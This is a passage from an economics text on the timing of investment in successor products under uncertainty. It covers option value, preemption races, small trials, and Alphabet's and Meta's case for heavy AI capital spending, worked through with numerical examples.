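If the entrant that can spend 300 waits a year, it gives up the first profit of 40 but saves 30 in interest, a net cost of 10 in next year's money. If it builds now, there is a one-half chance that it will have spent 300 on a successor worth only 200. Waiting avoids this expected loss of ½ × 100 = 50. Since 50 is more than 10, the entrant should wait.

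The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the gain from waiting. If it were 100 a year instead of 60, building today would be worth 282 and waiting 318, still a difference of 36. A small change in the bad outcome matters much more. If it were 28 a year instead of 20, the expected mistake would be 10 and the entrant would be indifferent. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why the good news has no effect. Once it arrives, a firm that invested early and a firm that waited earn the same profit from then on. They differ only beforehand, when the early firm collects some profit and the late one postpones the cost.

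Under Maoz's test, a firm should invest now if the project would be worth at least its cost even if its profit could fall from today's level but never rise above it. With *b* at 2, ruling out rises halves the project's value, so a successor worth 600 would be worth 300, exactly its cost. The test therefore gives the same threshold for the entrant as before. A successor worth 600 earns 60 a year, so a heavy tax on profits above 70 would make it less valuable without changing when the entrant should build it.

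The principle is consistent with the table in which more volatility raised the threshold. Volatility makes both good and bad outcomes more extreme, and only the worse bad ones give the firm a reason to wait. A huge possible market can still matter to an incumbent, because the principle takes today's profit as given and assumes that the firm loses none of the upside by waiting.

Bernanke also argues that uncertainty justifies delay only if waiting will reduce it. He illustrates how much news can change an estimate with an urn of white and black marbles. The share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the chance of success, and each observation adds a marble. If the urn holds one of each colour, another white marble raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. If it holds ten of each, the same marble raises it only to 52%. Early in a technology's life, when little is known, a firm can therefore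 learn a lot by waiting a year, but the case for waiting weakens as evidence builds up.

Another of his examples is an economy that imports energy after foreign producers form a cartel. Firms could build equipment that uses a lot of energy or equipment that saves it, and the better choice depends on whether the cartel will last. Until they know, investment can collapse, even though either kind of equipment seems better than holding cash. The published version, Bernanke (1983), argues more generally that events with uncertain long-run effects can cause investment cycles in this way. An incumbent that cannot tell whether a successor will win may similarly delay building factories for both the old product and the new one. If so, a fall in its total investment is weak evidence of which product it expects to succeed.

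### When waiting may bring a better technology

A firm may also wait because it hopes for a better technology. Good news then matters, since a firm that commits to today's version may miss tomorrow's. The models so far assume that improvements arrive at random, regardless of the state of the market. In *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs*, Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2021) argue that this is unrealistic when a technology is made for one industry. Aircraft makers, for example, develop new models when airlines are willing to buy them, which depends on air traffic.

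In their example, a firm can invest in the existing technology or wait for a new one that either of two outside developers could supply. Both developers face the same development cost, which the firm does not know. The new technology is worth more when demand is higher, and the developer who supplies it gets half of the extra value. Because the two are racing, one of them develops it as soon as that half covers the cost. Suppose demand has reached a record 100 without a breakthrough. The firm can infer that the cost is above the developer's share at 100. If demand then rises to 101, a breakthrough may arrive at any moment. If it falls to 90, no breakthrough will come, and the firm will learn nothing more about the cost, until demand climbs back past 100.

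The firm should therefore never invest in the existing technology while demand is at a record high, but only after demand has fallen far enough from its peak. The higher the peak, the higher the level of demand at which the firm invests. That level is always higher than it would be if no better technology were possible, and after some histories of demand it can be arbitrarily high. Cheaper development makes the firm wait longer, because a breakthrough becomes more likely. Décamps and colleagues draw a testable prediction that in booms firms should adopt new technologies that need outside developers, and in downturns they should buy the best existing technology.

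The argument applies to an incumbent that would buy the successor from suppliers, as airlines do. An incumbent that develops the successor in its own laboratories knows more about the cost.

### Estimating volatility for a product that does not exist

Some evidence suggests that firms behave as these models predict. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, a panel study of American manufacturers, found that uncertainty reduces investment, in a pattern that fits theories in which firms cannot undo their investments. This supports the direction of the effect, but a firm deciding about one successor also needs numerical estimates.

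McDonald and Siegel assume that a firm knows its project's current value because it could build the project and sell it at that price. A successor that does not exist yet has no such market price. In *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, Birkinshaw (2023) says a firm cannot be sure how quickly a new technology is developing, how anyone will sell it, or how it will affect existing products. The first two make the successor's value uncertain. The third also makes the incumbent's cost of replacing its product uncertain, because that cost includes the profit it would lose on the existing product.

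Volatility is even harder to estimate. An analyst can measure a share's volatility from years of prices, but an untried product has no price history. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the whole stock market at 20%, and a single untried product is very likely to be more volatile. A firm could use the share prices of companies that sell something similar, but those companies survived, so their prices may swing less than the successor's value would. The incumbent's own share price mostly reflects the old product. The model also assumes that volatility stays constant and that value moves without sudden jumps, but news about a new technology, such as a failed prototype or a successful launch, often makes its value jump.

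Errors in estimating volatility or the payout rate can greatly change the incumbent's threshold. Raising the volatility from 20% to 40% moves the threshold from 2,026 to 3,094, and a low payout rate can raise it much further. A manager who doesn't want to cannibalise the old product can therefore find a defensible volatility that justifies waiting.

It is safer to work out what volatility would change the decision. At a discount rate and payout rate of 10%, an entrant should build a successor worth 800 unless the successor's volatility is above about 46%. An incumbent earning a lasting profit of 100 a year from its old product should switch to a successor worth 2,000 only if volatility is below about 19%, and to one worth 4,000 only if it is below about 53%. Few people could say whether the volatility of an unbuilt product is 30% or 40%, but most would agree that it is above 19%, which is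 enough to conclude that the incumbent should wait if the successor is worth 2,000.

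## How rivals and small trials change the value of waiting

The entrant's threshold of 600 and the incumbent's 2,600 are both based on the assumption that the firm can build the successor whenever it is ready. If a rival could also build it, how long each firm should wait depends on how long it expects the other to wait.

### The race to go first

Suppose two firms with no old product can each build the successor. Building it costs 1,000 today, and the cost falls steadily by 10% a year. A firm alone in the market earns 80 a year, while two firms earn 30 each. The discount rate is 10%.

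Without a rival, a firm would wait until the cost had fallen to 400. Each year of delay saves it 10% of the cost in interest and another 10% because the successor gets cheaper, and at 400 that saving of 80 equals the profit it gives up. A firm that goes second will earn only 30 a year, so by the same reasoning it builds when the cost reaches 150. What each position is worth today depends on when the first firm builds:

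| Cost when the first firm builds | Years from now | Value of going first | Value of going second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.2 | 85 | 22.5 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 600 | 5.1 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 650 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 700 | 3.6 | −5 | 22.5 |

Each firm would like to go first at 400. But a firm that expects its rival to build at 400 does better to build at 401, and the rival then prefers 402. This stops at 650, because going second is worth more than building any earlier. The race brings the launch forward by almost five years and eliminates nearly three quarters of what going first would have been worth. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that the threat of preemption makes going first and going second equally valuable when there are two firms, but not necessarily when there are more.

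The argument has a technical gap, because a firm has no reason to build at 650 unless even a moment's delay would cost it the lead, and such behaviour is hard to describe in continuous time. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) closes the gap by letting the firms act only on fixed dates and then moving the dates closer together. The only outcome in which both firms behave alike then approaches the race, with each firm equally likely to build first.

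### How more rivals shrink the premium

In 2002 the economist Steven Grenadier asked what happens to the premium for waiting when demand is random and several firms can add capacity a little at a time. New capacity lowers the price of everything a firm already sells, so a firm with a small share of the market has less reason to hold back. With *n* equal firms, the multiple of cost at which they build is

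multiple = (n × e) ÷ (n × e − 1)

where *e* is the percentage by which sales rise if the price falls by 1%. Suppose *e* is 2, a unit of capacity costs 300, and the discount rate and volatility are 10% and 32%, as before:

| Number of firms | Value of a unit when firms build | Yearly profit of a unit at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 120 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 |
| 5 | 333 | 67 |
| 10 | 316 | 63 |
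| Very many | 300 | 60 |

The threshold falls from 600 towards the cost of 300, mostly with the first few rivals. But in the last column, firms in a crowded market still wait until a unit earns 60 a year, twice the interest on its cost. A unit earning 60 would be worth 600 to a firm that could keep rivals out. It is worth only 300 here because newcomers build whenever profit rises above 60, so its owner bears every fall in demand and gains little from the rises. A firm that uses the lower multiple must therefore use the lower value too. If it values the successor as though no rival will ever come, and builds as soon as that value reaches 300, it will build far too early.

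Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, object that Grenadier's firms follow plans fixed in advance and do not react to one another. If they did react, any firm could gain by building slightly sooner to discourage the others. Back and Paulsen find an equilibrium with such reactions in which the option to wait is worth nothing and every firm builds as soon as net present value reaches zero. That would put the threshold in the table at 300 even with only a few firms.

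Rivals lower the incumbent's threshold for building too. Without the premium for waiting, the threshold falls from 2,600 to 1,300. If the incumbent also expects a rival's launch to end its old profit at any moment, it should build at 300, as an entrant would.

### When rivals both hold back

Competition doesn't always make firms launch sooner. Suppose both firms are incumbents, each earning 50 a year from the old product, and the successor's cost falls as before. The first to launch earns 80 and cuts the other's profit to 30. Once both have launched, each earns 55.

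The firm left behind would gain 25 a year by following, so it launches when the cost reaches 125. The leader does best to launch at a cost of 150, which gives it less than two years alone. After that, both firms earn only 5 a year more than they did at the start. A firm that leads is therefore worth at most 491 today, including its old profit. If both firms instead wait to launch the successor until its cost has fallen to 25, about 37 years from now, each is worth 501 today.

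The firms can hold back without an agreement, but each must be confident that the other will do the same. If each fears that the other will launch, they race, the leader launches at a cost of 375, and each firm is worth only 441. Fudenberg and Tirole found that late adoption by both firms is an equilibrium if the gain from going first is small enough. With Steg's fixed dates, this restraint is fragile. If both boards meet once a quarter, a firm that launches one meeting earlier than its rival expects has the new market to itself for a quarter before the rival can respond. Each firm therefore has a reason to launch before the other, and they end up racing again. Restraint survives only if rivals can respond at once or if neither firm bothers with small gains.

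*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) adds uncertainty. In its model, two firms can each start a research project, and the first to succeed wins a patent whose value moves at random. Suppose a project costs 100 and succeeds at a rate of 20% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, a lone project breaks even when the patent is worth 150. At a volatility of 32%, a firm with no rival would wait until the patent was worth 300. With two competing firms, one starts at about 172 and the other at 375.

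At a volatility of about 71%, a firm with no rival would wait until a patent is worth 640 before starting a project, while two rivals may both wait until it is worth about 1,070. Rivals may wait longer because once one firm starts, the other risks losing the patent while it waits. Waiting is then worth less to the second firm, so it starts sooner. Each firm therefore prefers to put off the patent race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

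A single owner of both projects would start one when the patent was worth about 690 and the other much later, so rivalry delays the first project in this case. A dominant firm therefore cannot conclude that a successor is not worth building just because nobody is working on one. Racing is also an equilibrium at this volatility, so one firm that fears its rival will move first may be enough to start a race.

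### Two incumbents and one better product

Huberts (2016), in *Optimal timing of technology adoption by incumbents*, considers two firms that sell the same product and can each replace it with a better one. Each firm chooses when to add new capacity and how much to add. The result depends on how much better the new product is and how closely the two products compete.

Suppose each firm earns 50 a year from the old product, and switching costs 10 a year in interest. The new product is only slightly better and appeals to somewhat different customers. If one firm switches alone, it earns 70, and its rival earns 90 from having the whole old market. The rival will not follow, because sharing the new market would earn it only 60 before interest. So each firm wants the other to switch, and while both wait, each earns 50. Economists call this a war of attrition.

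If the new product is radically better, the firm that switches might earn 200 and leave its rival with 20. The rival then has to follow, the old product disappears, and both firms race to switch first. Huberts finds that firms also race if the two products are close substitutes, since the old product would easily lose customers to the new one.

A war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to switch first, is more likely when future demand is fairly certain. Firms then switch early, while the market is small, and the first to switch builds little capacity. Its rival can keep earning from the old market for a while and build a larger plant later. When future demand is more uncertain, firms wait until demand is higher before switching, and the first to switch then builds enough capacity to make going first more attractive.

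A firm that would rather go second may still have to lead. In one of Huberts's examples, the smaller firm would like its larger rival to switch, but the larger firm is in no hurry. When the larger firm did switch, it would build so much capacity that the smaller firm would earn about 0.53 per unit of demand, compared with 0.75 if the smaller firm switched instead. The smaller firm therefore goes first, and the larger one stays with the old product.

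These results depend on the firms being free to choose their capacity. If both had the same fixed capacity, the second firm would always follow. In the model, firms also have to give up the old product when they switch, so it does not cover an incumbent that sells both.

### Learning from the rival's result

A firm that invests second can also learn from the leader's results. In Dahl and Stokkereit's *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019), two firms can each invest in one of two technologies. As soon as the leader invests, both firms learn whether its technology earns a high or a low profit. The follower can then copy that technology at a reduced cost or try the other at full cost.

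Suppose either technology costs 300 and will earn 60 or 20 a year with equal probability, and copying costs 200. The leader's investment is worth 400 − 300 = 100. If it succeeds, the follower copies it and gains 600 − 200 = 400. If it fails, the follower tries the other technology, which is worth 100. On average the follower gains 250.

The leader also has the market to itself for a time. If that brings in an extra 40 a year, leading and following are worth the same when the follower needs a little under three years to catch up. If the follower catches up faster, neither firm wants to go first. In Dahl and Stokkereit's example, the firms race to lead in two separate ranges of demand and are reluctant to lead otherwise.

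### An entrant that chooses its date

The firms discussed so far have mostly had the same choices. *Disruptive Timing*, a paper in Management Science, instead models an entrant that picks when to launch a new technology, knowing that the incumbent will then decide whether and when to switch to it. Each technology improves through general progress, which helps every firm that uses it, and through a firm's own experience, which helps only that firm. The incumbent loses the benefit of its experience if it switches.

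Suppose the old product scores 100 for quality today and gains 5 points a year from general progress and 6 from the incumbent's experience. The successor also scores 100 today and gains 8 points a year from general progress, plus 6 for a firm that makes it. If the entrant launches now, the incumbent can switch without losing any quality. If the entrant waits five years, the old product will score 155 and the successor only 140, so the incumbent may well keep the old product. The entrant's product then gains 14 points a year against the incumbent's 11 and overtakes the old product after five more years.

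The advice reverses if the successor starts badly but improves fast. Suppose it would score 60 today and gains 15 points a year from general progress. If the entrant waits ten years, both firms' versions will score 210 and the incumbent can switch on equal terms. If the entrant launches now, its version will score 270 by then. An incumbent that switches in the tenth year will start and remain 60 points behind, because both firms then learn at the same rate.

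A successor that improves only moderately faster than the old product is more dangerous to an incumbent than one that improves quickly. The slower-improving successor looks inferior for years, during which the incumbent gets better at making the old product instead. If the successor improves quickly, switching may eventually be worthwhile even though the incumbent starts behind, and the incumbent and its rival then share the market.

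*Disruptive Timing* illustrates the late launch with Akamai and Cloudflare, whose networks deliver websites quickly around the world. Akamai, founded in 1998, built its network on specialised hardware. Cloudflare arrived with software running on ordinary hardware more than ten years after that approach became well known. As of 2025, Akamai had not switched to it. It's unclear whether Cloudflare delayed on purpose, but its late arrival would have had the same effect on Akamai either way.

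Samsung launched its first folding phone early, in 2019. The hinge let in dust, and the phone sold fewer than 500,000 units after Samsung had promised a million. By 2025 Samsung was selling its seventh generation, and Apple had yet to launch a folding phone. Samsung's experience may have deterred Apple, or Apple may have doubted that enough people wanted one.

In the model, profit depends only on the gap in quality, so an incumbent can't defend itself by cutting its price. This is a serious omission for a dominant firm with high margins, which could cut prices for years to slow the entrant.

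### Paying for information with a trial

A firm can also learn by paying for a small trial. For simplicity, suppose no old profit is at stake. A successor costs 300 and is equally likely to be worth 800 or nothing. The expected value of committing now is ½ × 800 − 300 = 100.

A trial costs 30 and shows whether the replacement would succeed before the firm has to spend the 300. Half the time the firm goes ahead and gains 500, and half the time it stops. Ignoring the delay, the plan with a trial is worth ½ × 500 − 30 = 220. This is 120 more than going ahead without a trial, because the firm has a one-half chance of saving 300 and spends 30 on the trial (½ × 300 − 30 = 120).

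Delay alone rarely makes committing at once better than running a trial. A one-year trial is worth 197, and it would have to take almost seven years before committing at once was better. The risk of losing the market to a rival matters much more. If committing now would secure the market, but a rival may take all of it during a one-year trial, the trial is better only when the chance of losing the market is below about 43%.

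A public trial also informs the rival, which can copy a success, as Dahl and Stokkereit's follower does. If the resulting competition cut the value of a successful product from 800 to 400, the trial would be worth only ½ × 100 − 30 = 20. A firm keeps more of the benefit if it can run its trial quietly or somewhere its rivals don't watch.

### Whether the firm will stop

The 220 figure assumes that the firm stops on bad news. If it always goes ahead, the trial adds 30 to the cost, and the project is worth 70 instead of 100. In this example, the trial is worth its cost if the firm stops at least one time in five when the news is bad. Even that may be difficult, because firms often find it hard to recognise bad news.

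Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who study business strategy, explained why it is hard to establish that a project has failed in a 2004 article on the limits of real options. The holder of a share option can see the share price but can't change it, and the option expires on a known date. A project has no expiry date, and its managers can influence the result. If customers reject the product, the team can improve it, aim it at different customers or find another use for the technology. It is very hard to prove that none of these will work.

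Each change of aim may look sensible. Suppose that after a failed trial the team proposes a new market, with another trial for 30 and a 10% chance of the same gain of 500. The trial is worth 50 − 30 = 20 on average, so the firm should agree. If the chance is really 2%, the firm loses 20 on average, and nobody has the data to tell which figure is right. The team can then make the same proposal for another market.

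The obvious remedy is to set the project's aim, budget and deadline, and the result that would end it, before the trial begins. Adner and Levinthal pointed out that a firm that holds a project to its original aim will discard some valuable discoveries. A reasonable compromise is to let the team change its aim but treat the new aim as a new project, which has to compete for money with everything else the firm could do. Treating a successor as an option is sound advice for a firm that works this way, but a firm that has never closed a project will get little of the value calculated for the option.

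### Trials that are too small

The opposite mistake is to run a trial that can't change the decision. Suppose the trial in the example gives the right answer only 60% of the time. The successor then has a 60% chance of being worth 800 after a good result and a 40% chance after a bad one. Even after a bad result, its expected value is 320, more than its cost of 300, so the firm should build it whatever the result, and the 30 spent on the trial is wasted.

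| How often the trial is right | Best choice after a bad result | Value of the project with the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Build anyway | 70 |
| 70% | Stop | 100 |
| 80% | Stop | 140 |
| 100% | Stop | 220 |

The trial has to be right more than 70% of the time to be better than committing now. A cheap trial with few customers, a poor version of the product or no real sales effort may be less accurate than that, and may also be biased towards failure. Before paying for a trial, a firm should ask which result would change its mind. If it cannot name one, it should run a larger trial or none.

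A trial may also be too small to deter a rival. Suppose a rival can enter for 300 and will earn 60 a year until the incumbent launches its own successor, and 20 a year after that. If the incumbent launches at once, entering is worth 200 − 300 = −100 to the rival. If the incumbent takes four years, entering is worth about 27. The trial therefore keeps the rival out only if it lets the incumbent launch at full scale within about three years. A laboratory prototype with no factory, suppliers or sales staff is unlikely to do that. For the same reason, *Disruptive Timing* advises incumbents to reduce the cost of switching in advance and to do so publicly.

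Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, even the smallest head start keeps rivals out of a patent race. The result depends on whether a firm that is behind can leap ahead of the leader. If it can, the incumbent has to keep investing after a small trial, as the wagon maker Studebaker did after its small early experiment with cars.

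## Is investing too little the greater risk?

A firm that waits or runs a small trial risks coming late. Executives at the largest technology companies argue that this risk is worse than the risk of building too much, and that a leader should therefore build ahead of demand.

In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, whether the industry was about to overbuild for AI. He replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He said any surplus capacity would last for years and Google could use it elsewhere in its business. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, reasoned similarly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would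 be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", because a company might plan for superintelligence in five years and see it arrive in three.

Neither company had retreated by late 2026. In October Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, said of long-term investment that "by the time you need it, it's too late", as Lake (2026) reports in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, said that the company would maximise its computing capacity for 2026 and 2027 but keep its options open on servers for 2028 and beyond. Meta is also moving money into AI from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. It is therefore cutting back an earlier bet on a successor product to help pay for AI.

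The argument has four premises:

1. Missing the successor would cost the firm more than overspending on it.
2. The successor is likely enough to come, from a rival if not from the firm.
3. Heavy spending now would secure the successor, and spending later would not.
4. The firm would survive if it turned out to be wrong.

Executives mostly talk about the size of the losses from investing too much or too little, but the choice also depends on how likely each loss is. A house fire costs far more than a year's insurance, but a policy can still be overpriced if a fire is unlikely enough.

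### The argument applied to the example firm

Let *p* be the chance that a rival launches the successor. The example firm's old product is worth 1,000 without a rival and, at a 25% decay rate, 286 with one, so harvesting is worth 1,000 − 714*p* on average. Switching is worth 500 either way, assuming the rival cannot hurt a firm that has already replaced its own product. The firm should switch only if *p* is above 70%.

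The regret from a choice is how much less it earned than the best choice would have, given what happened. If the firm harvests and a rival comes, its regret is 500 − 286 = 214. If it switches and no rival comes, its regret is 1,000 − 500 = 500. Overspending is the greater risk here, so the executives' argument supports the opposite of their conclusion.

A more valuable successor changes this quickly:

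| Successor's yearly profit | Value of switching | Regret if it harvests and a rival comes | Regret if it switches and no rival comes | Chance of a rival needed to justify switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 500 | 214 | 500 | 70% |
| 100 | 700 | 414 | 300 | 42% |
| 120 | 900 | 614 | 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 1,700 | 1,414 | 0 | None |

If the successor earns more than 130 a year, the firm should switch even if it will never have a rival, because the successor is the better business. If it earns less than about 59 a year, the firm should not switch even if a rival is certain.

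The table also assumes that a firm that harvests never gets another chance. As calculated earlier, a firm whose profit decays by 25% a year can harvest for three years, then switch, and end up with 571. If the successor that earns 80 a year is still available after a rival appears, waiting beats switching at once whether or not a rival comes. So the argument depends on Porat's claim that later is too late. Meta's own history raises some doubt about that claim. It set up a new AI laboratory in mid-2025, and in October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which Gerut calls its first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. A rich enough company can apparently become competitive again in little more than a year, although nobody knows yet whether Meta will earn back what it paid to do so.

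### Whether spending secures the successor

A firm can spend heavily and still lose. Suppose that a rival is certain to come and that spending 300 gives the firm a chance *q* of owning the successor. If it fails, it still has the old product, worth 286, but has lost the 300. Spending is better than harvesting if

q × (successor's value − 286) > 300

*q* must be above 58% if the successor is worth 800, 17.5% if it is worth 2,000, and about 3% if it is worth 10,000. The case for heavy spending therefore depends on how much the successor is worth and on the firm's chance of owning it. A firm that cannot defend an estimate of either has not justified heavy spending, however large the loss it fears.

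Zuckerberg expects the profits to be concentrated. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that whichever company is best at a given capability will get much of its value, though he doubted that one company would be best at all of them. If he is right, the investment has to make a company the best at something. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicts that the AI boom will destroy a massive amount of capital as cheaper open-source Chinese models take market share. In that case, the successor product would be widely used but earn its owners very little.

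Porat told Fortune that it was illogical to doubt the returns when Alphabet could not build fast enough to meet demand. But a shortage shows only that customers want more than is available at today's price. That price may be much lower once Alphabet and its competitors finish building. Gerut cites an analyst at S&P Global who expects spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

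Firms competing for the same prize can together spend as much as it is worth. Suppose four firms with no existing profit to protect each have an equal chance of winning a successor product worth 2,000. If competing costs each firm 400, each gains 100 on average, and together they spend 1,600. At 500 each, they spend the full 2,000. At 600, each firm loses 100 on average, yet it could still argue for investing on the grounds that it would regret losing the race.

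### How much to spend

A firm chooses how much to invest, but comparing the cost of missing out with the cost of overspending treats the choice as all or nothing. Suppose a rival is certain, the successor is worth 2,000, and spending 300 gives the firm a 50% chance of owning it. Spending another 300 raises this to 60%. Missing the successor costs 1,714, far more than 300, but the second 300 reduces the expected loss by only a tenth of that, or 171. The firm should therefore spend only the first 300.

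A better version of the argument uses a calculation that shops make when stocking goods that spoil. If each missing unit of capacity costs the firm 4 in lost profit and each surplus unit costs it 1, the firm should build until the chance of needing more falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, it should build 80, although it expects to need only 50. Deliberate overbuilding can therefore be right, as Pichai and Zuckerberg say, but only up to a point. If the firm can recover half the cost of surplus capacity by using it elsewhere, the right amount rises to about 89.

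In October 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta should build for the most optimistic forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. If it came later, Meta could use the extra computers to improve its recommendations and advertising, or sell capacity to other companies. In the very worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would lose some money to depreciation. The size of that loss depends on what Meta built. Two idle years would waste a tenth of a building that lasts 20 years, but two fifths of chips that last five. This is a good reason to prepare sites early and buy the servers later, as Meta plans to do for 2028.

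The resale market for computing capacity is less reliable than it looks. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta was getting many offers for its capacity at well above what it had paid, but those offers came during a shortage. If demand for AI disappoints, Meta's competitors will also have surplus capacity to sell.

### Choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities

A firm without a reliable estimate of *p* can still use expected value, because it only has to decide whether *p* is above or below 70%. The method becomes unreliable when the prize is enormous and the chance tiny. Suppose a firm can spend 300 on a 1% chance of a successor worth 100,000. The expected value is 1,000, but if the chance is really 0.1%, it is only 100, less than the firm spent. The firm is unlikely to have evidence that can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, so the decision depends on which estimate someone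 chooses.

Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not require the firm to choose a probability. The firm finds the largest regret each choice could cause and picks the choice for which this is smallest. If the successor would earn 80 a year, the firm harvests, because its largest regret is 214 from harvesting and 500 from switching. At 100 a year, it switches, because its largest regret is 300 from switching and 414 from harvesting. But with two choices and two possible outcomes, as here, the rule always gives the same answer as expected value with *p* set at 50%.

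The rule's recommendation can also change when the firm considers an option it will not take. Suppose the firm with the successor earning 80 a year could stake everything on buying the likely rival, a purchase that would be worth 900 if the rival succeeded and nothing if it did not. The largest regret from harvesting is now 900 − 286 = 614, while the largest from switching is still 500, so the recommendation changes from harvesting to switching. The firm rejects the purchase because it could cause a regret of 1,000.

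Avoiding ruin is a more limited rule. It excludes any choice that could bankrupt the firm and leaves the firm to choose among the rest by other methods. Suppose the example firm has debts of 400. If it harvests and a rival comes, its product is worth 286 and it fails. If it switches, it is worth 500 and survives. A cautious firm should then switch, even if *p* were 30% and harvesting had the higher expected value. This is the most convincing form of the under-investment argument, and it works even with a modest successor.

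But this assumes the spending is sure to work. Suppose instead that the firm has no debts and borrows 300 to build the successor. If the project fails and a rival enters, the firm owes 300 and owns a product worth 286, so it is insolvent. If it had used savings or sold new shares, it would be poorer but still in business. The same project can pass or fail this test depending on how the firm pays for it.

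Meta and Alphabet are far from insolvent, but they have less room for error than they did. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Meta's debt rose from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion, while its cash and marketable securities rose from $44.4 billion to $90.3 billion. Its cash and securities still exceeded its debt, but by $6.6 billion instead of $15.6 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the same quarter, in which it sold $12.4 billion of stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. When Pichai made his remark in 2024, Alphabet was spending about a quarter as much on capital projects, so his confidence that it could work through a surplus may not apply now.

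In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025 Meta prepared to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the new models. Its finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). A failed bet may also coincide with other trouble. On the day Meta published its results in October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over an old privacy scandal, a ruling Meta plans to appeal. A firm that checks whether it could survive a failed successor should assume that something else goes wrong in the same year.

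### Whose risk it is

Shareholders have reacted both negatively and positively to this spending. Meta's shares fell sharply in October 2025 after Zuckerberg told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A year later, Gerut reports, they rose by more than 5% after Meta announced growing revenue and nearly doubled capital spending. Unlike the firm, a shareholder can also own the rival.

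Suppose an investor owns the same fraction of the example firm and of an entrant that can build the same successor for 300. The entrant takes a quarter of the incumbent's remaining customers each year, and each customer is worth 1 a year to the incumbent and 0.80 to the entrant. If the incumbent harvests, its old product is worth 286 and the entrant is worth 571 − 300 = 271, for a total of 557. If the incumbent switches and the entrant stays out, the two are worth 500. Harvesting therefore costs the incumbent 214, but the investor prefers it because the two firms together are worth 57 more when customers stay longer with the more profitable product. If both firms build, the investor pays for the successor twice.

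If the successor earns 200 a year, the investor does want the incumbent to switch, because the incumbent would move all the customers at once. But leaving the switch to the entrant would cost the investor only 286, compared with 1,414 for the incumbent alone. Most of what the incumbent would lose would go to the entrant, which the incumbent's shareholders can also own.

The economist Michael Jensen made a general form of this argument in a 1986 article. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value, and argued that the firm should return it to shareholders. Managers prefer to keep it because a larger firm brings them more power and often more pay. His main example was the oil industry, which was rich after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration that earned less than the cost of capital,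 and some bought retailing and office equipment businesses. Jensen favoured debt because it commits managers to paying out cash.

Company reports calculate free cash flow by subtracting all capital spending, whereas Jensen subtracts only spending on projects expected to earn more than their cost. A company can therefore report negative free cash flow while spending money that Jensen would have had it return to shareholders. Debt also doesn't discipline managers in the way he hoped if they borrow to build more. Whether Meta or Alphabet fits his description depends on whether their projects will earn more than their cost, which is the original question. His argument does remove one reason for spending, since a firm's survival is not in itself a benefit to shareholders who can invest elsewhere.

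The best reply is that the incumbent may be able to build the successor for less. In the example with a successor earning 80 a year, the investor prefers the incumbent to switch if the entrant would have to spend more than 357 to build what the incumbent can build for 300. Igami estimated a much larger advantage for incumbent disk drive makers, whose adoption cost was less than half that of entrants. Meta claims a similar advantage in distribution, since 3.6 billion people use its apps every day. But an incumbent can sometimes transfer its advantage by licensing its technology or selling itself to the entrant, and then shareholders would not need the incumbent to run the successor.

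Employees cannot spread their risk in this way. Someone with fifteen years of experience in one company's systems has one job, and much of that experience may be worth little elsewhere. This is a reason to value the firm's survival, but heavy spending on a successor does not necessarily protect jobs. In May 2026, in the middle of its expansion, Meta announced job cuts affecting about 8,000 employees.

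A tax on dividends is not by itself a reason to keep money inside the firm, because the firm will presumably pay the money out one day and shareholders will owe the tax then. If the firm pays out 300 now and the tax is 20%, shareholders have 240 to invest in the entrant. At a return of 10% a year, that grows to 622 in ten years. If the firm instead keeps the 300 and earns the same return, it has 778 after ten years, which is also worth 622 after the tax. Taxes favor keeping the money in the firm only if shareholders would pay extra tax on their own investments along the way, or if tax rates are going to fall.

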